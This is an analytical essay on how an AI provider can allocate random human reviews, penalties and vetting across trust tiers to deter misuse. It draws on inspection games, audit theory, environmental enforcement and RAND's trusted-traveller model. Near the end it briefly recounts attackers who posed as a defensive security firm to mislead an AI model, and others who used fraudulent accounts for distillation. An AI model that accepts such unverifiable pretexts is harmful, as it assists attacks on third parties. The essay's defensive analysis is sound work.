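Von Stengel also lets the violator try more than once, with different rewards each time. His example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, the last of which completes a bomb. The inspector's best probabilities of checking don't depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, provided that the penalty for each attempt is proportional to its reward. This helps an AI provider, which doesn't know what its reviewers have missed.

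In 1966, Michael Maschler changed Dresher's game by letting the inspector announce a random strategy and commit to it. The best inspection probabilities stay the same, but the other side now complies while any inspections remain. At the equilibrium check rate, a user is indifferent between compliance and misuse, so an inspector who can commit to checking slightly more often makes compliance the better choice. Without that commitment, the inspector would check less once the user complied.

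Commitment greatly reduces the provider's expected loss. In the one-shot game, the loss falls from 2, nearly all of it due to occasional misuse or to checking for it, to about 0.1, the loss from reviewing 9.5% of the time. In the four-week game with the vetted firm, if a caught violation causes the provider half as much loss as an undetected one, von Stengel's formulas imply that commitment cuts the expected loss from 0.86 to 0.125. The remaining loss comes from the one-in-eight chance that the review happens early and leaves the firm free to misuse the model afterwards.

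Commitment also removes the paradox about penalties. A provider that has fixed its check rate above the threshold keeps checking at that rate even when misuse disappears, so a harsher penalty lets it deter the same users with fewer reviews.

A provider will find it hard to keep checking at the rate it promised, because if the policy works, reviewers read hundreds of honest accounts and find nothing, and somebody will propose giving them other work. Cochard, Le Gallo and Franckx (2015), in *Regulation of Pollution in the Laboratory*, experimentally studied an environmental agency's temptation to announce a high inspection probability and then secretly skip the inspections. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel" that decides when to inspect with a probability others can verify. An AI provider could ask an outside auditor to confirm how many reviews it made and that it chose the accounts at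 random, without publishing which ones.

### What people do in the laboratory

People don't calculate equilibria, so experimenters have paid volunteers to play inspection games. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the claim that penalties don't affect violations. Their 196 participants earned money in a quiz and then played 30 rounds in groups of four. Two members of each group could steal from each other, and each had an inspector who could pay to find out whether they had stolen. A successful theft earned 5 points. A thief who was caught lost a net 1 point in rounds with light punishment and 20 points in rounds with heavy punishment.

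An inspection always revealed a theft, so by the formulas above inspectors should have checked 83% of the time under light punishment and 20% under heavy punishment. Thieves should have stolen half the time under both. In fact, heavier punishment reduced both inspections and theft, and it reduced theft more. Inspectors cut back less than predicted, and thieves took less advantage of the cutback than predicted.

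Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are not fully strategic. This is more reassuring about ordinary customers than about professional attackers, who can study a provider for months and probably come closer to the equilibrium than volunteers do in 30 rounds.

Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2015), in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, kept the same pairs together for at least 70 rounds. One person in each pair played an employer who could pay to inspect, and the other played an employee who could work or shirk. An employee caught shirking lost that round's wage. In the single-round equilibrium, employers inspect 75% of the time and employees shirk 75% of the time. In the experiment, employers inspected at close to that rate, but employees shirked much less. The experimenters then let some employers punish or reward employees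 at a small cost to themselves, either only after an inspection or at any time.

| What the employer could add | Rounds with an inspection | Rounds with shirking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 46% |
| Punishment after an inspection | 56% | 29% |
| Punishment at any time | 55% | 29% |
| Reward after an inspection | 76% | 29% |
| Reward at any time | 32% | 15% |

Punishment seems to have worked mainly as a threat. When an inspection caught employees shirking, they shirked again in the next round about half the time, whether they received the maximum punishment or none.

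Rewards that could be given at any time worked best, but an AI provider would find them hard to copy. The employers could tell from their earnings whether an employee had worked, even without an inspection. A provider has no similar evidence of honesty, since a lack of flags may only mean that an attacker is careful. Rewards given after an inspection are a closer comparison. They reduced shirking as much as punishment did, but they didn't reduce the number of inspections.

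Users also have to know that the checks exist. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) put 675 people into groups of three. One member of each group could take money meant for the German Red Cross. This person knew the size of the fine but not the chance of detection, which another member had set at between 25% and 85%. When someone had chosen the fine deliberately, higher fines came with higher detection rates, but only about a third of the potential takers expected this. Another third thought a higher fine meant less detection, and the rest saw no clear relation.

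Higher fines still reduced taking, and there was weak evidence that people who expected a high chance of detection took less. A provider that threatens severe penalties but doesn't mention random checks probably benefits only from the first effect, which is a reason to publish the check rate, or at least a minimum.

All the formulas so far imply a sharp threshold, with full compliance on one side and misuse on the other. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), participants moved between two groups with different inspection rates and fines, depending on their record, and compliance changed less sharply than in the model behind the experiment. A provider that aims for 9.5% but manages only 7% should therefore still deter some people, and one that reaches 10% shouldn't expect to deter everybody.

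### Attackers whom no check rate deters

All of this assumes that users weigh gains against losses and have enough to lose, which isn't true of some of the attackers providers worry about most. A foreign intelligence service using an account in a false name is out of reach of the courts, so the provider can only take away its account. Others want the result so badly that no penalty matters. If an attacker stood to gain 1,000 and lose 20, the chance of being caught would have to be 98% to deter them.

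Checks can still slow these attackers down. With a 5% check rate and a 2.5% chance of catching each act, an attacker who carries on regardless averages 40 acts per account. Raising the check rate to 20% cuts the average to 10. Losing accounts this quickly is a minor nuisance for someone with throwaway accounts, but it could end the operation of someone who has to build a company with a year of history and two certified testers each time, as Anthropic's requirements for small testing firms would demand.

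A random check can also find misuse that the automated systems didn't flag, which the provider can then use to improve them.

But random checks are inefficient for finding rare attackers. In the running example, a random review of a vetted account finds a misuser once in 5,000 tries, compared with once in 57 for a flagged account. If the provider believed that nobody in the vetted half would respond to deterrence, it should assign nearly all its reviewers to flagged accounts and keep only a small random sample to learn what the flags miss.

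A provider can replace some routine human review with credible random checks, at least where customers have a lot to lose. Random checks can't replace blocking in the same way, because blocking works whether or not the attacker fears being found out.

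## How should a fixed number of checks be divided between tiers?

A provider that reviews accounts at random can check some tiers more often than others. In the running example, reviewers can examine 1,000 accounts a month, and 90 of the 100 misusers are in the unvetted half, so an unvetted account is nine times as likely to be a misuser as a vetted one. The provider could check unvetted accounts nine times as often, or check only unvetted accounts. Under a simple model of search, a less uneven split works better than either.

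### The square-root rule

*Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) shows how an inspector should choose whom to check when a large population contains one offender. The paper is about security screening by race or nationality, but the mathematics applies to any group whose members differ in risk.

Press assumes that the inspector knows each person's prior probability p of being the offender. Each check selects a given person with probability q and always recognises the offender if it selects them. (The letters follow Press, so here p is a risk and q is a rate of checking.) Selection does not depend on earlier checks, so the inspector may check the same innocent person repeatedly, as separate airport checkpoints do.

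If person j is the offender, it takes 1/q_j checks on average to find him. Averaging over everyone who might be the offender gives

mean number of checks = Σ p_j / q_j.

With uniform sampling of N people, every q is 1/N and the sum is N. If the inspector checks people in proportion to their risk, each person's q equals their p, each term is 1, and the sum is again N. Proportional checking finds a high-risk offender sooner, but it uses so many checks on innocent high-risk people that a low-risk offender takes much longer to find, and the two effects cancel exactly.

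Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013) prove in *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* that the sum is smallest, at (Σ √p_j)², when q is proportional to the square root of p. Someone nine times as risky as the average traveller should therefore face three times as many checks, as Scientific American's *Face Value* explains.

Suppose the provider in the running example is looking for one misuser, who has a 90% chance of being in the unvetted half. Uniform and proportional checking both need 100,000 checks on average. The square-root rule gives a quarter of the checks to vetted accounts. It needs about 66,700 checks to find an unvetted misuser and 200,000 to find a vetted one, for an overall average of 80,000. With full exemption, the provider needs only 50,000 checks if the misuser is unvetted, but it never finds the misuser in the other 10% of cases.

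The table compares the four policies. The third column shows what happens if the provider has misjudged the risk and the vetted half actually has a 30% chance of containing the offender. The last column is for the original example of 100 misusers, on the assumption that reviewers recognise all the misuse they see.

| Monthly checks (unvetted / vetted) | Mean checks to find one offender | Mean if the vetted half holds 30% of the risk | Misusers found per month |
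|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (500 / 500) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1.0 |
| Square root (750 / 250) | 80,000 | 107,000 | 1.4 |
| Proportional (900 / 100) | 100,000 | 189,000 | 1.6 |
| Full exemption (1,000 / 0) | 50,000 in 90% of cases, otherwise never | 50,000 in 70% of cases, otherwise never | 1.8 |

### What the rule assumes

Press assumes that the inspector knows the risks exactly, which Scientific American calls "a tall order". An AI provider has at best a rough idea of how many misusers have passed its vetting. The square-root rule still works fairly well with a rough estimate. If the vetted half holds three times as much risk as the provider thought, the rule does slightly worse than uniform checking, while proportional checking takes almost twice as long.

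The assumption of no memory fits an AI provider less well than an airport, because the provider can record which accounts it has reviewed. Hoogstrate and Klaassen show that an inspector with a complete list and perfect recognition should go through it once, starting with the riskiest people. In the example this takes about 30,000 checks on average. But a clean review covers only past use, and the account's owner may start misusing the model the next day. Working down a list is also predictable, and at 1,000 checks a month, vetted customers would know they had more than four years before their first review. A provider could avoid most of the wasted repeat checks by checking recently cleared accounts less often, but still sometimes.

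Reviewers also miss some misuse. If they recognise misuse in group j with probability s_j, the mean number of checks becomes Σ p_j / (q_j s_j), and the best q_j is proportional to √(p_j/s_j). The provider should therefore check a group more often if its misuse is harder to recognise, as it may be among vetted security testers. If reviewers recognised half of the misuse in unvetted accounts but a quarter in vetted ones, the vetted share of the checks would rise from 25% to 32%.

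A provider that samples sessions instead of accounts also needs to correct for heavy users having more sessions to sample. Hoogstrate and Klaassen make the same point about frequent flyers, who pass more checkpoints and should face a lower chance of inspection at each. If vetted accounts had three times as many sessions as others, the provider would have to sample their sessions at one-ninth of the ordinary rate to check each account a third as often. This works only if a reviewer who draws one session also reads the rest of the account's history.

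The most serious objection is that Press minimised the average length of the search, which doesn't help an airport stop a suicide bomber. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, points out that a suicide bomber attacks only once, so the airport needs to stop him on his first attempt. The best policy is then to check only the people with the highest risk. In Meng's example, an airport can check 220 of 880 passengers. The terrorist escapes 75% of the time under uniform sampling, 34% under the square-root rule, and 15% if the airport checks only the 220 riskiest passengers.

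The best policy moves towards uniform sampling as the provider gets more chances to catch the offender, but the shift can take a long time. Suppose the provider in the running example wants the highest chance of finding its one offender within a fixed number of months. By Meng's criterion, it should ignore the vetted half unless it has at least 110 months. Each unvetted account has only a 2% chance of being reviewed each month, so it takes about nine years of checks that find nothing before an unvetted account is no more suspicious than a vetted one.

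If the risks were known and fixed, a provider that wanted results within a year or two would have little reason to check vetted accounts. The better reasons to check them are that the risk estimates may be wrong and that exempting a tier may change who joins it.

### When offenders respond to the check rates

Press's model assumes that the offender doesn't react to the inspector. An offender who could choose his tier would prefer the vetted one under the square-root rule, because he would last three times as long there before being caught. If he could enter either tier equally easily, the provider would do best to check both at the same rate, since any other division would leave one tier in which he lasted longer. Vetting makes the vetted tier harder to enter, so a provider can check vetted accounts somewhat less, but it can't learn how much less from a study of past offenders.

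Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, analyse people who lie about which group they belong to. An auditor announces in advance how often it will audit each kind of claim. People then either tell the truth or make a false claim that brings a larger benefit, such as claiming to be poor enough for a welfare payment. An audit reveals whether a claim is true, and the auditor penalises anyone it catches lying. With trust tiers, the equivalent audit would re-examine the evidence a customer gave during vetting. It would expose impostors but not genuine members who misuse the AI model.

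The audit rates create a single threshold. People whose honest benefit is smaller than the expected value of the best available lie will tell that lie, and people whose honest benefit is larger will tell the truth. To keep the value of every lie down to some level u, the auditor must audit claims to a given type with probability

(benefit of the claimed type − u) / penalty.

Suppose ordinary access is worth 1 to an impostor, access to a cybersecurity tier is worth 3, access to a specialised tier is worth 6, and the penalty for a false claim is 20. To make lying worth no more than ordinary access, the provider would have to audit 10% of users in the cybersecurity tier and 25% in the specialised tier. It wouldn't need to audit ordinary users, because nobody has to lie to get ordinary access. Audits for false claims should therefore become more frequent as privileges increase, whereas a conventional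 trusted tier gets fewer checks.

In practice, the auditor should audit slightly more often than these rates. Das and colleagues assume that people who are indifferent between lying and honesty do whatever is worst for the auditor. In one of their examples, the auditor gets a payoff of 0.25 by auditing exactly a quarter of the high claims and almost 1.9 by auditing a tiny fraction more. Because of this jump, an exactly optimal rate may not exist, but their algorithm quickly finds rates with payoffs as close to the best as the auditor wants.

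They also prove that the auditor gains nothing by waiting to see how many people claim each type before setting audit rates. This holds when the auditor pays for each audit and penalties rise proportionally no faster than benefits. Under those conditions, a provider could publish fixed rates without losing the ability to deter false claims.

When an auditor has a fixed number of audits, each additional liar reduces every other liar's chance of being audited. If the auditor has too few audits, everyone may claim the top type, no matter how it divides them. In the three-tier example, the provider can rule this out only if it can audit more than 15% of all users, so 1,000 audits would be enough for at most about 6,700 users. Vetting before entry helps because it turns away most false claimants, so the audits only have to deter those who might get through.

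*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) asks which pieces of evidence an organisation should verify. In its model, a firm scores applicants on several features, such as income and qualifications. Applicants can improve some features honestly and fake others. The firm announces how often it will check each feature that people can fake, and what will happen to applicants it catches faking.

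An applicant stops faking a feature once the expected penalty, which is the check rate times the loss from being caught, is at least what he saves by faking. In the paper's example, it costs 0.6 to earn a credential honestly, 0.3 to fake an income and 0.2 to fake a statement of assets, and being caught costs 2. If the firm checks each fakeable feature 5% of the time, faking costs 0.4 for income and 0.3 for assets, including the expected penalty, so the applicant fakes the statement of assets. If it checks 40% of the time, those costs rise to 1.1 and 1.0, so he earns the credential honestly.

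Their main theorem is that the scoring rule affects the choice of checks only through how much it lets impostors save by faking each document. A provider that knew those savings could decide what to verify without knowing anything else about its admission rules. If each impostor has only one practical way to cheat, the provider should add checks wherever the next one deters the most valuable amount of faking for its cost, which may not be where individual impostors gain the most.

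Dividing a fixed number of checks becomes much harder if impostors can switch between routes. Closing one route is then useless unless the provider also closes the others. Anthropic's Red Team Access, for example, accepts any of several kinds of evidence from testing firms. If Anthropic re-examined only the accreditations, a determined impostor could use another kind of evidence. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best division is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. A provider can still calculate the best division exactly when there are only a few kinds of evidence.

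In this model, when checks sometimes wrongly implicate honest applicants, the firm's accuracy is highest at the rate of checking that just deters faking. Any further checks only add false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of those accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts the harm prefers milder penalties and more checks. If faking becomes more profitable, the planner checks more often and leaves the penalty unchanged. An AI provider could do the same when it adds a stronger model to a tier.

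### Tiers that users earn by their record

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti leave repeated dealings and reputation out of their model. But a provider could let customers earn fewer checks by behaving well, and take that privilege away when it catches them misusing its AI.

In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington used this idea to explain why many firms obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. His regulator has a lenient group, with few inspections and low fines, and a strict group, with more inspections and higher fines. If the regulator catches a firm in the lenient group breaking the rules, it moves the firm to the strict group. The firm can return only after it passes an inspection, and even then only with some probability. A firm in the strict group therefore has two reasons to comply, since it avoids the fine and may return to the lenient group.

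Cason and Gangadharan's laboratory version shows how large this effect can be. In the strict group, participants faced a 50% chance of inspection and a fine of 300, so breaking the rule cost 150 on average. By Harrington's formulas, a firm in this group should comply at a cost of up to about 350 per period if a clean inspection gives it a 90% chance of leaving it, but only up to about 170 if that chance is 10%.

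The scheme's weak point is the lenient group, where a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 mean that a violation costs only 10 on average. A firm with a moderate cost of compliance breaks the rule while it is in good standing, then complies until it returns to good standing. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) shows that a regulator who wants full compliance gains nothing from dividing firms into two groups. A firm that always complies doesn't care how strict the other group is, so the lenient group's own inspections and fines must be enough to deter it. Harrington's scheme saves inspections only if the regulator can accept some violations, as an AI provider might with spam but not with biological weapons.

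A trust tier can do better than this if membership includes something that honest users value. A firm that never misuses a stronger model would still be hurt by losing access to it, but may hardly mind more frequent reviews. In the last section, it took a 40% check rate to deter the vetted firm, which had a gain of 5 and a loss of 20. If the firm would also lose access worth 1 a month for ten months, its loss would be 30 and the required rate would fall to about 29%.

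In 1984, Joseph Greenberg proposed a harsher system for tax enforcement, with a third group for habitual offenders that nobody could leave. Cason and Gangadharan note that this can greatly reduce violations, but only if inspectors never make mistakes. If they occasionally find an honest taxpayer guilty, everyone eventually ends up in the third group and the inspectors have to check them all. A provider that never reconsiders its bans would slowly lose honest customers in the same way, so demotions need an appeal or an expiry date.

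Friesen looks for the cheapest way to get partial compliance. The regulator moves firms into the strict group at random, regardless of their record, and releases them only after a clean inspection. It then doesn't need to inspect the lenient group at all. An AI provider could similarly choose some vetted accounts at random for a period of close review. But Friesen's firms know which group they are in and break the rules whenever they are in the lenient one, so the scheme would be unsuitable for preventing serious misuse.

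### Tests of record-based checking

Experiments confirm that people behave worse in the lenient group. In Cason and Gangadharan's experiment, 114 students each decided 61 times whether to comply. When compliance cost 200 and passing an inspection usually moved them out of the strict group, they broke the rule 89% of the time in the lenient group and 37% in the strict one. Harrington's model predicts 100% and 0%. Violations in the strict group rose to 49% when it was hard to leave, so the chance of returning to the lenient group did deter some violations.

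Cason and Gangadharan describe a similar experiment by Clark and co-authors, in which participants complied 12% of the time in the lenient group and 75% in the strict group. Friesen's version needed slightly fewer inspections than Harrington's, though Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection.

In a tax experiment by Alm and co-authors, participants whose random audit found a violation then faced guaranteed audits of either their future returns or their past ones. Auditing future returns worked less well, because people could cheat until the first audit and then report honestly while they were being watched. That strategy failed when the audits covered past returns. Environmental regulators often can't reconstruct past emissions, but an AI provider that keeps logs can reread everything it still holds. With 30-day retention, it can look back only a month, which weakens deterrence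 of longer operations.

Field evidence also supports increasing scrutiny after a violation. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study by Helland of American pulp and paper mills, in which regulators inspected violators more often for the next three to six months. Eckert found that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, although the effect was small. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, studied US air-pollution enforcement, which imposes higher fines and a special designation on repeat offenders. They estimated that ending this escalation while keeping fines constant would increase the damage from pollution by 164%. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the behaviour of regulators and plants, because nobody has ended the policy.

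*Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation for why firms comply despite weak penalties, the pattern that puzzled Harrington. It suggests that the US Environmental Protection Agency tolerates some violations to get more compliance elsewhere. Firms' compliance therefore doesn't prove that they are trying to protect a good record.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives a reason to be careful with random checks. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for some industrial plants, and assigned the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the ones the regulator chose itself. The researchers estimated that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as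 the same number of random ones would have, even though the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted.

AI providers should probably expect something similar, with flags serving the same purpose as the regulator's local knowledge. But unlike a factory, which can't easily pass itself off as a cleaner one, an attacker can try to look like a good customer, and he knows what to imitate if tiers are based on customers' records.

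### Offenders who build a clean record first

Suppose a provider checks 10% of sessions for new customers and 1% for customers with no detected misuse in the past year, and that its reviews recognise half of the misuse they cover. An attacker who needs 40 sessions has an 87% chance of being caught if he starts immediately. If he first uses the account innocently for a year, his chance of being caught falls to 18%. A year of subscription fees is a small price for that reduction, though the delay might deter an ordinary criminal.

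A long clean record may also be weak evidence of honesty. With the last section's 0.5% monthly chance of detection, someone who misuses the model every month has a 94% chance of going a year without a reviewer noticing. The provider would learn a little more from the absence of automated flags, but only about misuse its software can recognise. It should therefore base the privilege on how many reviews a customer has passed rather than how long ago they joined.

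Even passed reviews don't show what a patient attacker plans to do next. A provider can limit the damage by lowering an account's check rate gradually, keeping a minimum rate for every tier, and returning an account to the ordinary rate when its use changes sharply. It can also require more than a good record before giving access to the most dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can build a good record with harmless work.

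### What only a random sample can measure

A provider can use a random sample to estimate how much misuse its software and vetting have missed, because the sample includes accounts that nobody had a reason to suspect.

A random sample that contains no misuse still puts an upper limit on the misuse rate. If a share r of a tier's sessions involved misuse, the chance that n random sessions would contain none is (1 − r)^n. With r at 1 in 1,000 and n at 3,000, that chance is 5%. A provider that reviews 3,000 random sessions and finds no misuse can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, the 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of sessions reviewed.

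This assumes that reviewers would recognise any misuse in the sample. If they recognise only half of it, the limit doubles to about 1 in 500. Misuse that no reviewer could recognise doesn't affect the result. A provider could test its reviewers by secretly adding staged examples of misuse to the sample.

In the running example, the square-root rule gives vetted accounts 250 checks a month, or 3,000 a year. The vetted half contains 10 misusers among 50,000 accounts, a rate of 1 in 5,000. If reviewers recognise half of the misusers they check, a year of random checks has a 74% chance of finding none. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 5,000, the provider would need about 30,000 clean reviews, which would take ten years. Checking single sessions would make this even harder, because most of a misuser's sessions may be innocent.

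The same sample is much better at detecting a large change. If attackers learned that the vetted tier was worth entering and the number of misusers there rose from 10 to 100, a year of checks would find three of them on average, with a 95% chance of finding at least one. The provider would then know that its estimate of the tier's risk was badly out of date.

The provider can still make this kind of measurement with unequal check rates, as long as it knows the rates and none of them is zero. It can weight each discovery by the inverse of the check rate for that tier. With 750 monthly checks on unvetted accounts and 250 on vetted ones, a misuser found in the unvetted half represents about 67 accounts, and one found in the vetted half represents 200. These estimates are rough when discoveries are rare.

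## Does a trusted tier still help when attackers get into it?

A provider that checks vetted users less can check everyone else more. This can improve security even if some attackers are in the vetted tier, provided there aren't too many of them. Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated that limit for airport security in *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (2011). At the time, fear of infiltration was a major obstacle to lighter screening for trusted US passengers. A transport-security journal published the paper in 2012.

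### How many attackers a tier can absorb

In the RAND model, screeners spend an amount of effort r on each traveller. Effort can mean time, staff or equipment. The chance that they detect an attacker is

detection = 1 − e^(−r).

As screeners put in more effort, detection rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 100%. Experiments on how long people take to spot threats in baggage X-rays produce similar curves. Total effort is fixed, so any effort the screeners save on trusted travellers goes to screening everyone else.

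Suppose ordinary screening detects 60% of attackers. Then e^(−r) is 0.4, so r is about 0.92. If half of all travellers are trusted and get half the usual effort, r falls to 0.46 for them and rises to 1.37 for the others. Detection is then about 37% in the trusted line and 75% in the other.

Without the programme, 40% of attackers get through. With it, about 63% of those in the trusted line get through and 25% of those in the other line. If x is the share of attackers who are in the trusted line, the programme helps when

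0.632x + 0.253(1 − x) < 0.4,

which means when x is below about 0.39. More than a third of all attackers could be trusted travellers, and the airport would still stop more of them than it did with uniform screening.

The public might not see it that way. If 30% of attackers were in the trusted line, the share of attackers getting through would fall from 40% to 37%, but slightly more than half of those who got through would have used the trusted line. Jackson and colleagues warn that a programme may not survive an attack by one of its members, even if it has made flying safer overall.

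The break-even share falls as ordinary screening improves. With half the travellers trusted and their screening halved, it equals s / (1 + s), where s is the square root of the share of attackers that ordinary screening misses. The break-even share is 31% at 80% detection and 18% at 95%, because when screening is already good, extra effort raises detection only a little, while a cut lowers it a lot. As detection approaches zero, the share approaches one half.

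Random review in the running example is close to that last case. The provider reviews 1% of accounts a month, so it misses nearly all misusers in any given month. Ten of the 100 misusers are in the vetted half. If the provider moved all its random checks to the unvetted half, it would catch more misusers than with uniform checking unless at least 40 of the other 90 also got into the vetted half.

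The size of the tier matters too. A very small cut in screening helps whenever the tier's share of attackers is lower than its share of travellers, but a large cut needs a wider gap between the two shares. Cutting checks on a small, specialised tier also frees little effort for screening everyone else. If a tier held 1% of accounts, cutting its checks by 75% would increase the effort on everyone else by less than 1%. With 60% detection to begin with, the cut would help only if fewer than about 0.7% of attackers were in the tier. A provider can have other reasons to check a small group of security testers less, but it won't catch more attackers elsewhere by doing so.

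Jackson and colleagues also assume that an attacker does the same damage from either line. In an AI tier, members may have a stronger model or fewer blocks. If an undetected attacker in the tier did five times as much harm as one outside it, the break-even share in the first example would fall from 39% to 11%. This compares the tier with giving members the same access and checking them like everyone else. The 10% in the running example would then be just below the break-even share.

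### What vetting adds

The fuller version of the RAND model includes applications and background checks. Some members of the public and some attackers apply for trusted status. Vetting rejects most of the attackers and, by mistake, some honest applicants. Rejected applicants go back to the ordinary line.

In the main example, 100 attackers try to get through in a year. Ordinary screening stops 80 of them, so 20 get through without a programme. The table shows how many get through with a programme if the airport picks the best possible cut in screening each time.

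| Attackers who apply | Half the public applies, vetting rejects 70% of attackers | Half the public applies, vetting rejects 90% | A tenth of the public applies, vetting rejects 70% | A tenth of the public applies, vetting rejects 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 7.5 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| 25% | 13.3 | 8.9 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 10.4 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| All | 19.6 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

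The weaker vetting wrongly rejects 20% of honest applicants, and the better vetting wrongly rejects 10%. The heading of RAND's table gives 20% for the better vetting too, but this is a misprint. The text and the note below the table both give 10%, and the formula reproduces the published results only with that figure.

Jackson and colleagues sort the results into four cases:

- Many honest people apply and few attackers do. The airport should cut trusted screening as far as the model allows, and the number of attackers who get through can fall by half.
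- Any cut helps, but a moderate one helps most. If a quarter of the public and a quarter of attackers apply and the vetting is the weaker kind, the best cut is 56%, and 18.5 attackers still get through.
- Every cut does harm. If half of the attackers apply but only a tenth of the public, the weaker vetting lets in 15% of the attackers and 8% of honest travellers.
- A small cut helps and a large one does harm. If every attacker and half the public apply, again with the weaker vetting, the best cut is about 16%, which stops less than half an attacker more per year. Cutting by more than about a third is worse than having no programme.

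An airport can't know which case it is in, because it can't count the attackers who apply. Suppose it expects none to apply and cuts trusted screening by 75%, but they all do. By the RAND formula, about 26 attackers get through with the weaker vetting, compared with 20 with no programme. With the better vetting, 13.4 get through, hardly more than the 13.3 with the ideal cut. So good vetting both keeps attackers out and makes a wrong guess about how many will apply much less harmful.

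How good the vetting has to be depends on who applies. If detection starts at 60%, the cut is 75%, and every attacker and half the public apply, the vetting would have to reject about 70% of the attackers. Jackson and colleagues find that in extreme cases it may have to reject more than 95%. Wrongly rejecting honest applicants matters less, since each rejection only slightly reduces the effort the programme frees, although a high rate of wrongful rejections could put people off applying.

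RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) repeats the main finding but adds two conditions. The effort saved must go into better screening of everyone else, and many people must join. An AI provider can't assume it will meet the first condition, because relaxing a filter doesn't by itself free any reviewers.

An attacker in the RAND model loses nothing by applying and failing, and the same may be true of some impostors who apply to an AI provider. Anthropic says applicants it rejects for its Cyber Verification Program can apply again after seven days. If vetting stopped 90% of impostors at each attempt and attempts were independent, 65% of them would get in within ten attempts. Attempts aren't independent, since a forged document that fails once will probably fail again, but a persistent applicant can also bring better forgeries. A provider should therefore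 keep a record of failed applications and check repeat applications more closely.

Jackson and colleagues suggest making it risky for attackers to apply, for instance by requiring an in-person interview with a real chance of arrest. In their simulations, the arrests themselves improved security only slightly, while deterring other attackers from applying had a much larger effect.

### Why some screening has to remain

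The RAND model never cuts screening of trusted members by more than 75%. Some members might carry a weapon without knowing it or because someone has threatened their family. Vetting can't rule this out, because these members are who they say they are, so only a search at the checkpoint can find the weapon. Keeping some screening also limits what an attacker can attempt, since with none he could bring a weapon of any size.

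Jackson and colleagues admit that the 25% minimum is arbitrary. They add that varying the remaining screening over time, partly at random, might make a lower minimum safe.

Their own formula doesn't explain the advantage of random variation. If a full search detects 60% of attackers, spending a quarter of the usual effort on every trusted traveller detects 20% of the attackers in that line. Fully searching one trusted traveller in four takes the same effort and detects 15%. Random variation most likely helps because an attacker who knows what a light search covers can prepare for it, but can't be sure of avoiding a full search.

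The formula probably also overrates light checks of AI accounts. A reviewer who has a quarter of the usual time to read a month of logs may see only a few innocent-looking fragments of a long project. If a hurried review recognised less than 15% of misuse, the provider would do better to review one in four vetted accounts properly.

### The limits of the RAND model

All the numbers in the RAND paper are assumptions. There was little public information on how well airport screening worked, and Jackson and colleagues found no agreement in the research on how accurate different background checks are. The paper is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting how many attackers a real programme would let through.

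Real screening also doesn't improve as smoothly with effort as it does in the formula. An airport either buys a new scanner or doesn't, and extra guards may have nothing to do. A single detection probability hides large differences between a small bomb and a big one. In AI monitoring, reviewers may be unable to recognise some misuse however long they look at it, whereas in the formula, detection approaches 100% with enough effort.

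Many attackers would look for another way in if the checkpoint would catch nine out of ten of them, so the assumption that they keep coming through it is the most generous one. Jackson and colleagues mention airport employees, who can reach secure areas with limited screening after a modest background check. If a strict trusted-traveller programme pushed attackers towards jobs at the airport, it would lose much of its benefit. Attackers could similarly get to an AI provider's models through the contractors and software companies that handle them.

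### Joining an AI tier under a false identity

RAND considered three ways attackers could get into the trusted line. They could join it themselves, trick or force a member into helping, or recruit a member who had been honest when he joined. All three have counterparts on AI services, although most known cases involve ordinary accounts rather than members of a trusted tier. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse found only one case on its most capable models. It involved illicit distillation, which means training a rival model on the answers of another company's model without permission.

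In the best-known case of a false identity, the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers posed as a legitimate cybersecurity firm conducting defensive tests (Fortune, 2025). They only had to convince the AI model, which couldn't check the claim. A cybersecurity tier gives extra access to users who make the same claim, but it asks for evidence. This makes the lie harder to pull off but more useful to an attacker who succeeds.

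Ordinary false accounts are clearly easy to get in large numbers. Anthropic found that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Another Chinese company, Alibaba, used nearly 5,000 accounts in one group, and when Anthropic banned them, it quickly moved its traffic to a second group. No one could build 5,000 testing firms with a year of history each, but an attacker who wants a trusted account for hacking may need only one.

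Attackers with real credentials are a harder problem for vetting. Anthropic describes an espionage group whose members included two computing students in China. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive cyber job at another. In a separate case, an extortionist claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies he was extorting. Anthropic's programme is open to people who earn such rewards, which is reasonable because most of them are honest. But a record of real security work is much better evidence that someone has the skills than that he will use them honestly.

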